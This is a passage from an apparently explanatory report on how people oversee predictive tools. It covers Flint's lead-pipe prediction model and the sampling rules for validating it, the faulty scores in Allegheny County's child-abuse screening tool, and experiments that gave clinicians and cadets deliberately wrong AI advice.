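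The researchers tested the model on 1,606 held-out homes whose pipes crews had already identified. The AUROC averaged 0.94 over repeated tests of this kind. The model caught 97% of the hazardous lines and wrongly flagged about 27% of the safe ones. (One passage in the paper swaps the two error rates, but only this reading fits its overall accuracy of 91.6%.) A city could easily overlook a weakness in the test, which is that the held-out homes came from the same pool as the training homes, and crews had chosen many of them because they looked dangerous. About 78% of the homes in that pool had hazardous lines, far more than in Flint as a whole.

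The same skew had already misled people once. In the autumn of 2016, 165 of the first 171 digs (96%) in one phase found lead in the public part of the line, although the records had suggested lead at only 40% of those homes. The programme had picked homes with high lead readings and vulnerable residents, mostly in three neighbourhoods. The researchers then estimated that 20,600 to 37,100 homes would need new lines. By late 2018, the hazardous lines already found plus those the researchers thought remained came to about 13,000 or 14,000. Empty houses, which made up about a third of the city's homes, may explain some of the gap.

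### Digging to learn and digging to remove lead

A full excavation cost about $2,500 if the pipe was safe and $5,000 if crews replaced it. The researchers wanted a cheaper way to learn about ordinary homes, and contractors suggested the hydrovac, a truck that loosens soil with a jet of water and sucks it out of a small hole. A hydrovac check cost as little as $250 and usually needed no permission from the resident. The hydrovac could not get through pavement, so 20% to 25% of attempts failed.

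Abernethy and colleagues used the two kinds of digging for different purposes, in a cycle:

1. The model estimates the chance of a hazardous line at every home that nobody has opened yet.
2. Hydrovac crews check homes chosen by a partly random draw, which favours homes where the model is unsure.
3. The researchers add the results and run the model again.
4. Replacement crews go to the homes with the highest estimated chance of a hazardous line, and their findings also go back into the model.

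Crews would find a lot of lead by always going to the homes with the highest scores, but they would learn little about the rest of the city. Choosing every home at random would let them learn about the whole city but waste many expensive digs. In the researchers' simulations, the best homes for a hydrovac check were those with about a 70% chance of a hazardous line.

Checking the pipe before digging adds $250 at every home and saves a $2,500 excavation at each home with a safe pipe, so it pays for itself when the chance of a safe pipe is above 10%. Allowing for failed attempts raises that threshold to about 13%. The crew should therefore dig without checking at a home with a 98% chance of lead, but check first at a home with a 70% chance.

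The researchers simulated the first 18 months of the programme and found that, with their method, 98% of replacement visits would have been to homes that needed one, compared with the actual 81%. The average cost of each successful replacement would have fallen from $5,818 to $5,196, saving enough over 18,000 replacements to pay for about 2,100 more. These savings are hypothetical, and the actual 81% cannot be credited to the model alone. The researchers had wide discretion over the hydrovac checks, but they acknowledge that the model had less influence on which homes got replacements because those decisions were more political.

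### The year without the model

At the end of 2017, Flint gave a $5 million contract to AECOM, a large engineering firm, to speed the work up. AECOM stopped using the model's predictions. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), an article by Alexis Madrigal of The Atlantic, gives the results:

| | Homes opened | Hazardous lines found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole city, through 2017 | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70% |
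| Whole city, 2018 to mid-December | 10,531 | 1,567 | 15% |
| Fifth Ward, January to August 2018 | 163 | 156 | 96% |
| Second Ward, January to August 2018 | 1,220 | 46 | 4% |

At the earlier rate, crews could have found those 1,567 lines with about 2,200 digs instead of 10,531. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AECOM, because the 2017 team had worked in the areas with the most lead, and the share of lead lines was bound to fall as crews removed them. But plenty of lead remained. The model predicted hazardous lines at 80% of homes in the Fifth Ward, the old core of the city, and crews found them at an even higher rate in their few digs there. They dug mostly in the two wards where the model predicted the least lead. Water Online (2019) cites a statistical analysis submitted to a court, which found that the 2018 method did worse than picking homes at random.

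The 8,964 digs that found no hazardous line cost between about $2.7 million, if all were hydrovac checks at $300 each, and $22 million, if all were full excavations. The delay in replacing hazardous lines at other homes mattered more than the money. Eric Schwartz, one of the model's builders, estimated in a court filing that 4,964 to 6,119 homes still had hazardous lines. Madrigal writes that the 2017 method might have reached nearly all of them during 2018.

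Nobody seems to have tested the model and found it inadequate. The previous team's contract ended in October 2017 and AECOM's began on 28 December, so the two teams never worked together. Schwartz sent AECOM's project manager five emails between January and May 2018 and got no answer. The manager said his firm had only a "heat map" of the city, while Schwartz said the researchers had offered a database with a score for every address. A handover clause in the contract that named the scores and the person responsible for using them might have prevented much of this.

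### Why officials wanted to dig everywhere

The city had better reasons to dig at every home than the results suggest. In mid-2018, crews found lead in lines that had looked like copper when small hydrovac holes exposed too little of the pipe. Mayor Karen Weaver then ordered full excavations, which she said gave residents a "100 percent guarantee". No model could offer that guarantee, since even a model that missed only 3% of hazardous lines, as this one did in its own test, would leave about 180 in the ground in a city with 6,000 of them.

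Residents also had little reason to accept a probability from the authorities who had let the water poison them. AECOM's manager doubted that they would ever trust a computer model. Weaver recalled people complaining, "You did my neighbor's house and you didn't do mine." WaterWorld's *Lead Pipes and Machine Learning* reports that residents saw the selective digging as unfair and that their mistrust of the model added to the complaint. City council members wanted to see work in their own wards. A dig that finds copper also has some value, because the family no longer has to wonder whether their pipe is lead. The 46 households in the Second Ward with hazardous lines benefited from a policy that did not skip them.

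These are good arguments for checking every home eventually, but they don't justify the order in which crews dug. The city could have promised everyone an inspection and still started with the homes most likely to have lead. In 2018, crews found hazardous lines in about 96 of every 100 digs in the Fifth Ward and about four of every 100 in the Second Ward. Another year's wait in the Second Ward would usually have only delayed confirmation that a household's pipe was copper, while many of the households waiting in the Fifth Ward were using lead pipes.

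The city could also have noticed the problem early, since it had the result of every dig. A 4% success rate would already have been obvious after the first 100 excavations in the Second Ward. But the city had no agreed success rate below which someone would stop and reconsider.

Flint went back to the model in early 2019, under pressure from outside. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group suing the city on behalf of residents, had argued in court that Flint was not removing lead as fast as it had promised, and the state had said it would suspend payments for the work. The share of digs that found hazardous lines then rose from 15% to 70%, according to *MLive*, a summary of local reporting on the website of BlueConduit, the company that the model's builders founded. The figure comes from the researchers, though it matches the share that crews had found through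 2017. Michigan Public (2019) noted that the "on-again, off-again" use of the model had raised concerns about the programme's efficiency.

### Why a team must also check the cases a tool calls safe

The 70% figure the model is known for is a positive predictive value (PPV). It measures the share of a city's digs that found lead, but not how much lead the city missed. Suppose two cities have 10,000 homes each, and in both, a tool flags 3,000 homes and crews dig at all of them.

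| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Lead lines found at the 3,000 flagged homes | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| PPV | 90% | 90% |
| Lead lines at the 7,000 unflagged homes | 7 | 1,400 |
| Sensitivity | 99.7% | 66% |
| Lead lines expected in 364 random checks of unflagged homes | 0 or 1 | about 73 |

Digging at flagged homes gives the same result in both cities, no matter how many crews dig or how carefully they record what they find. City B would learn about its 1,400 missed lines only by digging at some homes the tool had marked safe, and a few hundred would be enough.

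Flint accidentally ran a version of this test when AECOM's crews dug in wards where the model predicted little lead. They found little, which is good evidence that the model had not missed many hazardous lines there. A random sample would have produced similar evidence for a small fraction of the cost.

The homes have to be chosen at random. Michigan's environment department, EGLE, warns in its *Minimum Service Line Material Verification Requirements* against adding any "logic" to the choice, such as picking homes from certain decades or parts of town, because this can bias the results. It also notes that a random sample cannot show what is under any particular building, or how far one neighbourhood differs from the average.

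### How many homes to check

Federal rules now require this kind of test. The Lead and Copper Rule Improvements, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in October 2024, require water systems to find their lead lines and, in most cases, replace them within about ten years. Replacement crews will discover most false alarms when they dig. To find misses, each system must also inspect a random sample of the lines it has recorded as non-lead. The sample covers lines that a model classified as non-lead, but leaves out lines that are already well documented: those installed after lead pipes became illegal, inspected at two points, or replaced earlier (EPA, 2024).

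Inspectors must look at each chosen line in at least two places, including both parts if the utility and the homeowner each own one. This would have caught many of Flint's mistaken "copper" records, which often described only one end. If the owner refuses access, the system picks another line at random. That is practical, but it could bias the sample if people who refuse tend to live in older houses.

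The required number of checks comes from a standard formula for estimating a percentage. For a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence:

checks = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ 0.05²

Here p is the true share of lead lines, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors that gives 95% confidence. Since nobody knows p in advance, the formula uses 50%, which gives the largest answer: 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025 = 384. A small system needs fewer, because each check covers a noticeable part of the whole. For N lines, the number becomes

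384 ÷ (1 + 383 ÷ N)

For a pool of 2,000 lines, the number to check is 384 ÷ 1.19, or about 322. Systems with fewer than 1,500 lines in the pool check 20% of them.

When lead is rare, the sample can bound its rate more tightly than the 5-point margin suggests. This matters because a city would hardly be content to know only that between 0% and 5% of its "safe" pipes were lead. Suppose all 322 inspections find no lead. If a share p of the lines were lead, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)³²². That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.93%, so the true rate could still be about 0.9%, or about 18 homes in 2,000.

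| Lines recorded as non-lead | Required checks | Share that could still be lead if no check finds any | Number of lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 13.9% | about 14 |
| 2,000 | 322 | 0.93% | about 18 |
| 10,000 | 371 | 0.80% | about 80 |
| 100,000 | 384 | 0.78% | about 780 |

An exact calculation that accounts for the lines already inspected gives slightly lower figures of 12 lines in the smallest system and 16 in the one with 2,000. The smallest system still gets by far the weakest assurance, even though it inspects the largest share of its pipes. It would have to inspect nearly every line to bring its possible rate below 1%. The rate in the largest system is low, but hundreds of families there could still have lead pipes.

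The federal rule sets no pass mark for these checks. A water system that finds a lead line recorded as "non-lead" must report it, correct its inventory and do whatever the state requires. EPA advises the system to work out whether the error was a one-off or came from a fault in the method. If the method was at fault, the system may have to reclassify other lines as unknown. Most systems have until the end of 2034 to finish these checks, so a wrong "non-lead" record could go uncorrected for years.

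### The rule and its models in 2026

The American Water Works Association, which represents utilities, has challenged the rule in court. NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026) reports that a federal court was due to hear the case on 30 September 2026, with the Trump administration, NRDC and other groups defending the rule. The case was still active that day, when Rolnick, Thompson and colleagues (2025) last updated their summary, *American Water Works Association v. EPA (Lead and Copper Rule Improvements)*. States are preparing for the rule anyway. The California State Water Board adopted emergency regulations in August to carry it out (*Notice of Proposed Emergency Rulemaking*, 2026). Compliance begins on 1 November 2027.

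EPA's *LCRI Service Line Inventories* (2026) encourages utilities to use predictive models, including AI models, if the state approves them. It describes a simple version in which a utility inspects a random sample of its lines of unknown material and, if it finds no lead, records the rest as non-lead. Willson's *EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections* (2026) reports that critics think the agency's new guidance gives utilities work-arounds that could delay replacement.

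One of its provisions lets a water system that inspected lines while building a model ask the state to waive the later validation, provided the inspections were at least as strict. This is reasonable if the model made its predictions before anyone inspected those pipes, but pipes used to train the model cannot test it fairly. EPA (2025) recommends testing on data held back from training, though the held-back homes are representative only if the water system originally chose them at random.

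States differ widely in what they require. The New Mexico Drinking Water Bureau (2024) requires a workplan and must approve it. CDM Smith's *What states accept predictive modeling for inventory development?* lists 19 states that decide case by case. According to BlueConduit, which sells predictive models, Texas requires no prior approval and sets no thresholds of its own. Ohio has no specific guidance, and BlueConduit notes that water operators there must choose their own thresholds, usually without training in data science.

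Massachusetts has some of the most detailed requirements. MassDEP (2025), the state's environment department, has required written approval for the use of predictive models since July 2025. A line with at least an 80% chance of lead counts as lead, one with 15% or less may count as free of lead, and lines in between stay unknown. Residents with unknown lines get a letter giving the estimated likelihood of lead as an exact figure or a range. If more than 5% of a model's predictions prove wrong, the state can return all of them to "unknown".

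The 15% cut-off and the 5% limit can conflict. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 homes a 10% chance of lead. The system may record all of them as lead-free, but about 100 will have lead, twice the error rate the state allows. A utility can catch this by averaging the predicted chances for all the lines it plans to call safe, and it should do so before telling residents that their pipes are safe. If the average is near or above 5%, it needs a stricter cut-off.

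## Child-protection screening in Allegheny County when the scores were wrong

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, takes reports of child abuse and neglect by telephone. State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse. For most other reports, mainly of neglect, staff decide whether to "screen in" the family, which means sending an investigator to the home, or screen it out. Staff make more than 80 of these decisions a day, and a wrong one can leave a child in danger or put a family through a needless investigation.

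Staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a prediction tool, since August 2016. An older version of the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* explains that staff had previously screened out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48% of the lowest-risk ones. Those risk levels presumably came from the tool's own predictions, so the figures show that staff decisions conflicted with the predictions, but not which were right.

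### What the tool predicts and who can override it

For each child in a household, the tool estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. Its inputs include birth records and the family's history with child protection, the courts and the jail (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). Race is not an input. Removal is only a stand-in for harm, because it depends on what an investigator finds and what a judge decides. The first version of the tool, used until November 2018, also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county dropped that prediction because repeat reports can have causes other than serious abuse or neglect.

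The tool converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, with about 5% of children at each score. Staff see only the highest score in the household, which tends to raise the scores of large families. If siblings' scores were unrelated, about 15% of one-child households would score 18 or more, compared with about 48% of households with four children. Siblings' scores are probably similar, so the real difference is smaller.

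A call screener recommends what to do and a supervisor makes the final decision. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, sets out the rules:

- If the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the home, staff see a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of a number. The software selects an investigation by default, and only a supervisor can override it.
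- If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least 7, staff see a "low-risk protocol" notice. The default is to screen the family out, but supervisors can override that too.
- In all other cases, staff see the number and there is no default.

Investigators never see the score, so it cannot directly influence what they conclude about a family.

### Sixteen months of faulty scores

For about 16 months after the launch, a fault caused some database queries to return zero, so the tool could score a family with a long history as if parts of that history did not exist. Deliberately introducing such errors would have been unethical, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to test whether staff followed wrong scores.

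The researchers recalculated the score that staff should have seen for each report and compared it with the score displayed. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly correct. The researchers excluded reports that the county had to investigate and reports about families with open cases. That left 11,802 reports for which staff had seen a score and could choose whether to investigate. If staff had based their decisions only on the displayed score, families with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whether the score was right or wrong.

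At that time, a removal score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in" flag, which only a supervisor could override.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports, both before and after the launch | about 45% |
| Reports that merited the flag, before the launch | 58% |
| Reports that merited the flag, after the launch | 71% |
| Reports that showed the flag, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
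| Reports that showed the flag by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | about 30% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, but too low | almost 60% |

Staff were best at catching scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they were about twice as likely to investigate those whose score understated their risk. The investigators' findings support these choices, since more than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

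Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated cases with overstated scores less often only in the highest range of scores, and they still investigated 57% of the families flagged by mistake. Some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway, because a correct score of 17 is also high.

Among reports that merited the flag, the share investigated was about the same whatever score appeared on the screen, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. This does not prove that staff noticed the errors, because the same pattern would appear if they decided from the call and the records and paid little attention to the score. But the share of such reports investigated rose from 58% to 71% when the tool arrived, and the researchers knew of no other policy change at the time. Perhaps the tool prompted staff to read family histories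 more carefully, though the study cannot show this.

The "correct" scores could also be wrong, because the researchers calculated them later and records can change as a case develops, for example when staff identify a different adult as the suspected abuser. If investigations led to more such updates, these scores would partly reflect the decision to investigate, and staff would look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought these changes mattered less than the false zeros.

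Besides the score, staff had what the caller had told them and direct access to the county's records, where the history that the tool had read as zero was still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that call screeners made their recommendation before they ran the tool, which would have given a wrong score less chance to influence them.

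### How often supervisors overrode the flag

The figures in the table imply that staff overrode 34% of the mandatory flags they were shown. The county cites an earlier estimate of about a quarter, and Cheng and colleagues found 21%. The studies differed in whether they counted reports or children. The 21% is probably too low because it comes from a dataset that the county later corrected, which lowered the overall share of children screened in by about 10 percentage points.

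Even by the lowest estimate, "mandatory" was a default that supervisors often rejected. It is much harder to establish whether they were right to reject it.

### Why the records cannot settle who was right

The county learns different things about a family depending on whether it investigates, which researchers call the selective-labels problem. Suppose 100 reports score 18 or above, and staff investigate 70 and override the flag on 30. The county then has investigation findings for only the 70.

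| | Investigated | Screened out |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 70 | 30 |
| Removals on record within two years | 28 | 3 |
| Removals if the county had investigated everyone | 28 | anywhere from 3 to 30 |
| What nobody can observe | how the children would have fared without an investigation | what an investigator would have found |

1. Among the investigated families, 28 of 70 flags led to a removal, a PPV of 40%.
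2. Among the families screened out, 27 of 30 had no removal, so the overrides appear to have been right 90% of the time.
3. However, a court will rarely remove a child from a family that nobody has investigated. A child who was screened out usually enters the removal records only if someone reports the family again, so some of those 27 families may have hidden a serious danger.
4. If an investigation would have led to a removal in all 27, every override was wrong and the tool's PPV across the 100 reports was 58%. If it would have done so in none of them, 27 overrides were right and the PPV was 31%. The county's records would be identical in both cases.

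An investigation can also prevent the predicted harm and make a correct prediction look wrong, as happened with the shift alerts in the first section. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) uses real child-welfare data to estimate the chance that someone reports a family again within six months. The chance would be about 30% if the agency screened everyone out and 20% if it screened everyone in. For every 1,000 families, investigations and the help that follows would therefore prevent about 100 repeat reports.

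Evaluators have therefore had to use imperfect measures of accuracy. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision to screen out as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Two months without a new report is weak evidence that a child is safe, but by these measures the tool made decisions to investigate more accurate and may have made decisions to screen out slightly less accurate.

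Small changes in the data can reverse the result. Cheng and colleagues first found that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, while staff using it were right for 46.5%. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculation with corrected data from the county and got 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for staff. They concluded that the data could not show which was more accurate.

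A better test uses an outcome recorded whether or not the agency investigates, such as a child's hospital treatment for an injury. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado, in which workers could see the score for some families but not for others. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries. Workers looked at the score only after someone had read the whole allegation aloud. The trial is good evidence that a score can help staff protect children, but it did not separately test workers' decisions to override the score, and hospital records miss much neglect.

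### How screeners reason about a score

In 2021, researchers watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. Their paper, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), describes several cases in which staff knew something the tool did not take into account. One high score seemed to come mainly from a father's records, but staff overrode it because the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Another family had a low score, but staff screened it in because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative who was not in the tool's data. Staff also discounted high scores they thought came from separated parents repeatedly reporting each other.

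Most of the staff knew very little about how the tool worked, because managers deliberately withheld the details for fear that staff would change the inputs to get the score they wanted. Staff experimented instead, for example by running the tool with and without one family member to see how the score changed. The county's 2024 paper acknowledges that some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it.

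Good reasons for an override can be hard to tell from excuses. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of case discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. Workers paid attention only to very high or very low scores. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said the tool relied too much on old records or lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision. People who work this way will resist wrong scores, but also correct ones that should have changed their minds.

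### Racial gaps with and without staff

Critics feared that the tool would lead the county to investigate more Black families. In their corrected figures, Stapleton and colleagues compare actual decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child in a household that scored 15 or more.

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap (percentage points) |
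|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The racial gap in decisions was much smaller when staff used the tool than it would have been if the tool had decided alone, but only slightly smaller than before they had the tool. Most of the workers interviewed were not trying to reduce the gap. One worker, quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), said a prison term 10 years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today."

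Rittenhouse and colleagues found a larger improvement with data from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were about 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and the tool narrowed that gap by about 3 points. It also cut the gap in removals within three months by about half. Most of the change was among high-risk reports, where the software selects an investigation by default, so the default may have mattered more than the score. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool, but their comparison with the county's earlier practice is the right one for deciding whether to keep it. The hypothetical policy is a reason to keep staff in the process, and the county says it never intended to remove them.

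Before-and-after figures can also reflect unrelated changes. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) reports that the share of investigated neglect reports leading to an open case fell by 20% after the tool's introduction. The share fell by 18.4% for abuse reports, which the county investigates whatever the score, so the tool probably had little to do with the fall.

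### Outside criticism and the county's replies

The American Civil Liberties Union audited the tool's design in *The Devil is in the Details* (2023). According to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, the audit found that the tool led to higher screen-in rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) cites an Associated Press report that the US Justice Department was also scrutinising the tool.

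The county has published rebuttals accusing the Associated Press and the author Virginia Eubanks of inaccuracies. Its main defence is that staff make every decision and that racial gaps have narrowed since the tool arrived. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the tool made existing disparities worse, but it does not address whether a family should get a higher score because a member is disabled. In discussion groups, parents, lawyers and social workers also objected to the growing surveillance of families and said the money would do more good if it went to families. The county's 2024 paper says such concerns "did not appear justified", but evidence that racial gaps have narrowed does not resolve the objection to surveillance.

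The county was still using the tool in late October 2026, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The page describes the score as the estimated likelihood of "harm" within two years, which blurs the difference between harm and a court-ordered removal. The county has replaced the version that showed the faulty scores, so the results from 2016 and 2017 are better evidence of how staff use a score than of how accurate today's tool is.

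### How far the result carries to other staff

The faulty-score study is good evidence that experienced people with their own sources of information can resist some wrong scores. It is much less reassuring about a supervisor who sees a shift alert and little else. That supervisor has nothing to compare the alert with, and so has no reason to use the right to override it. Even in Allegheny County, staff could correct for the fault only because it affected the tool's copy of the data. If the records themselves had been blank, staff would have had little besides the telephone call to go on.

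Experience of screening calls without the tool may also fade. Of the nine call screeners interviewed in 2021, at least four had never done the job without it. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the score more closely than those of colleagues who had worked there before the tool was introduced. This isn't a problem when the score is right, but newer staff might have followed more of the wrong scores in 2016 and 2017. Experiments that give people deliberately wrong advice can test that more directly.

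Staff overrides also did not end the fault quickly. A safety team could find a similar fault sooner by comparing how often each input is zero in current use and in the training data. It could also recalculate a random sample of scores each week from the original records, and look for clusters of overrides that give the same reason. If staff write down their own judgement before they see the score, the team can later tell whether the score changed their minds. Allegheny County plans to give screeners feedback on which overrides improve or weaken decisions. For that feedback to be fair, the county will need evidence beyond removals, such as hospital records.

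## Experiments in which clinicians were given wrong AI advice

Researchers can test whether people notice wrong outputs by deliberately showing them some. They prepare cases with known answers, decide at random who sees the wrong advice, and compare the groups' decisions. This avoids the problem in Allegheny County, where researchers could not tell from the records which overrides were right. Most of these experiments give clinicians written or past cases, so no patient is harmed.

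### A deliberately skewed model

Jabbour and colleagues published an early large trial in *JAMA* in 2023. Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the trial, which ran from April 2022 to January 2023 with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

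Participants judged two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. Three predictions came from a standard model and three from a version the researchers had deliberately skewed. About half the participants also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. Without AI, accuracy was 73.0%.

| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
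|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Skewed model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, and that difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial can't rule out a modest benefit from explanations, but they clearly did not make up the full loss.

Skewed predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as standard predictions raised it. If the same effects held in practice, a tool without explanations would make clinicians less accurate overall once more than about 20% of its predictions were skewed in this way (0.2 × 11.3 ≈ 0.8 × 2.9).

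An experiment with mammograms found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the ratings up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

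| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was incorrect. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that AI risk estimates swayed senior trainees in breast imaging far less than junior ones, but it had only 20 trainees, too few to measure the difference precisely.

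People may follow wrong advice from any source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI.

### Doctors with AI training

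Training is an obvious remedy, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results of a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had already received it. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences led the trial, which ran from June to August 2025. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically. The trial's registration, listed on MedPath as *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, also required hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating content.

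Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical references. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. The errors were subtle but clinically significant, and the researchers expected trained doctors to be able to spot them. About 70% of participants chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

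| Measure | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap in reasoning scores on the other three was about 28 points.

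The trial shows that doctors were still vulnerable to errors they had the medical knowledge to catch after 20 hours of general instruction that included critical evaluation. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors' scores would have fallen further.

### Why explanations often fail to expose errors

Later studies of explanations mostly agree with Jabbour and colleagues. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction. Adding a map of the image areas that had influenced the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

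*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and members of the public on decisions about teaching. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants who saw written reasoning were significantly more likely to answer incorrectly. Highlighting the relevant passages did not have this effect.

A radiology experiment found the opposite for overall accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, researchers randomly assigned 101 physicians to receive no advice or one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a standard answer, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. They left the model's own mistakes in place. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that physicians given step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate.

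The two results are compatible, because an explanation can improve overall accuracy by persuading people to follow a tool that is usually right. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI gave correct advice in 75% of trials. Participants made the right choice about whether to follow it 61.8% of the time with basic advice and 66.9% with more detailed advice and explanations. The extra information made them follow the AI more often but did not help them tell right advice from wrong.

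Across all versions, participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Since three-quarters of the advice was correct, they rejected about 28% of the correct advice (20.8 ÷ 75) and 39% of the wrong advice (9.7 ÷ 25). They could therefore spot some errors, but not well enough to justify overriding the AI so often. They made the right choice in about 64% of trials, but would have been right in 75% if they had always followed the AI.

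A safety team that tests explanations should therefore report how often users follow correct outputs separately from how often they follow wrong ones. Links to sources may be more useful than explanations because users can check them. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect answers, while clickable sources made people more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

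### Wrong advice outside medicine

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were all aged 25 or under and had some university education. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

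In the easier rounds, cadets had an estimated 8% chance of following wrong AI advice, compared with 18% for the public. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. This information made almost no difference to the public, who changed their answer in 11.7% and 11.4% of rounds respectively. Whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a person made little difference to either group.

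The cadets had been taught about AI at the academy, but the study cannot show that this caused the difference. The researchers had surveyed the public three years earlier and could not assign people to West Point at random. After they adjusted for the difference between the two groups, participants' AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice.

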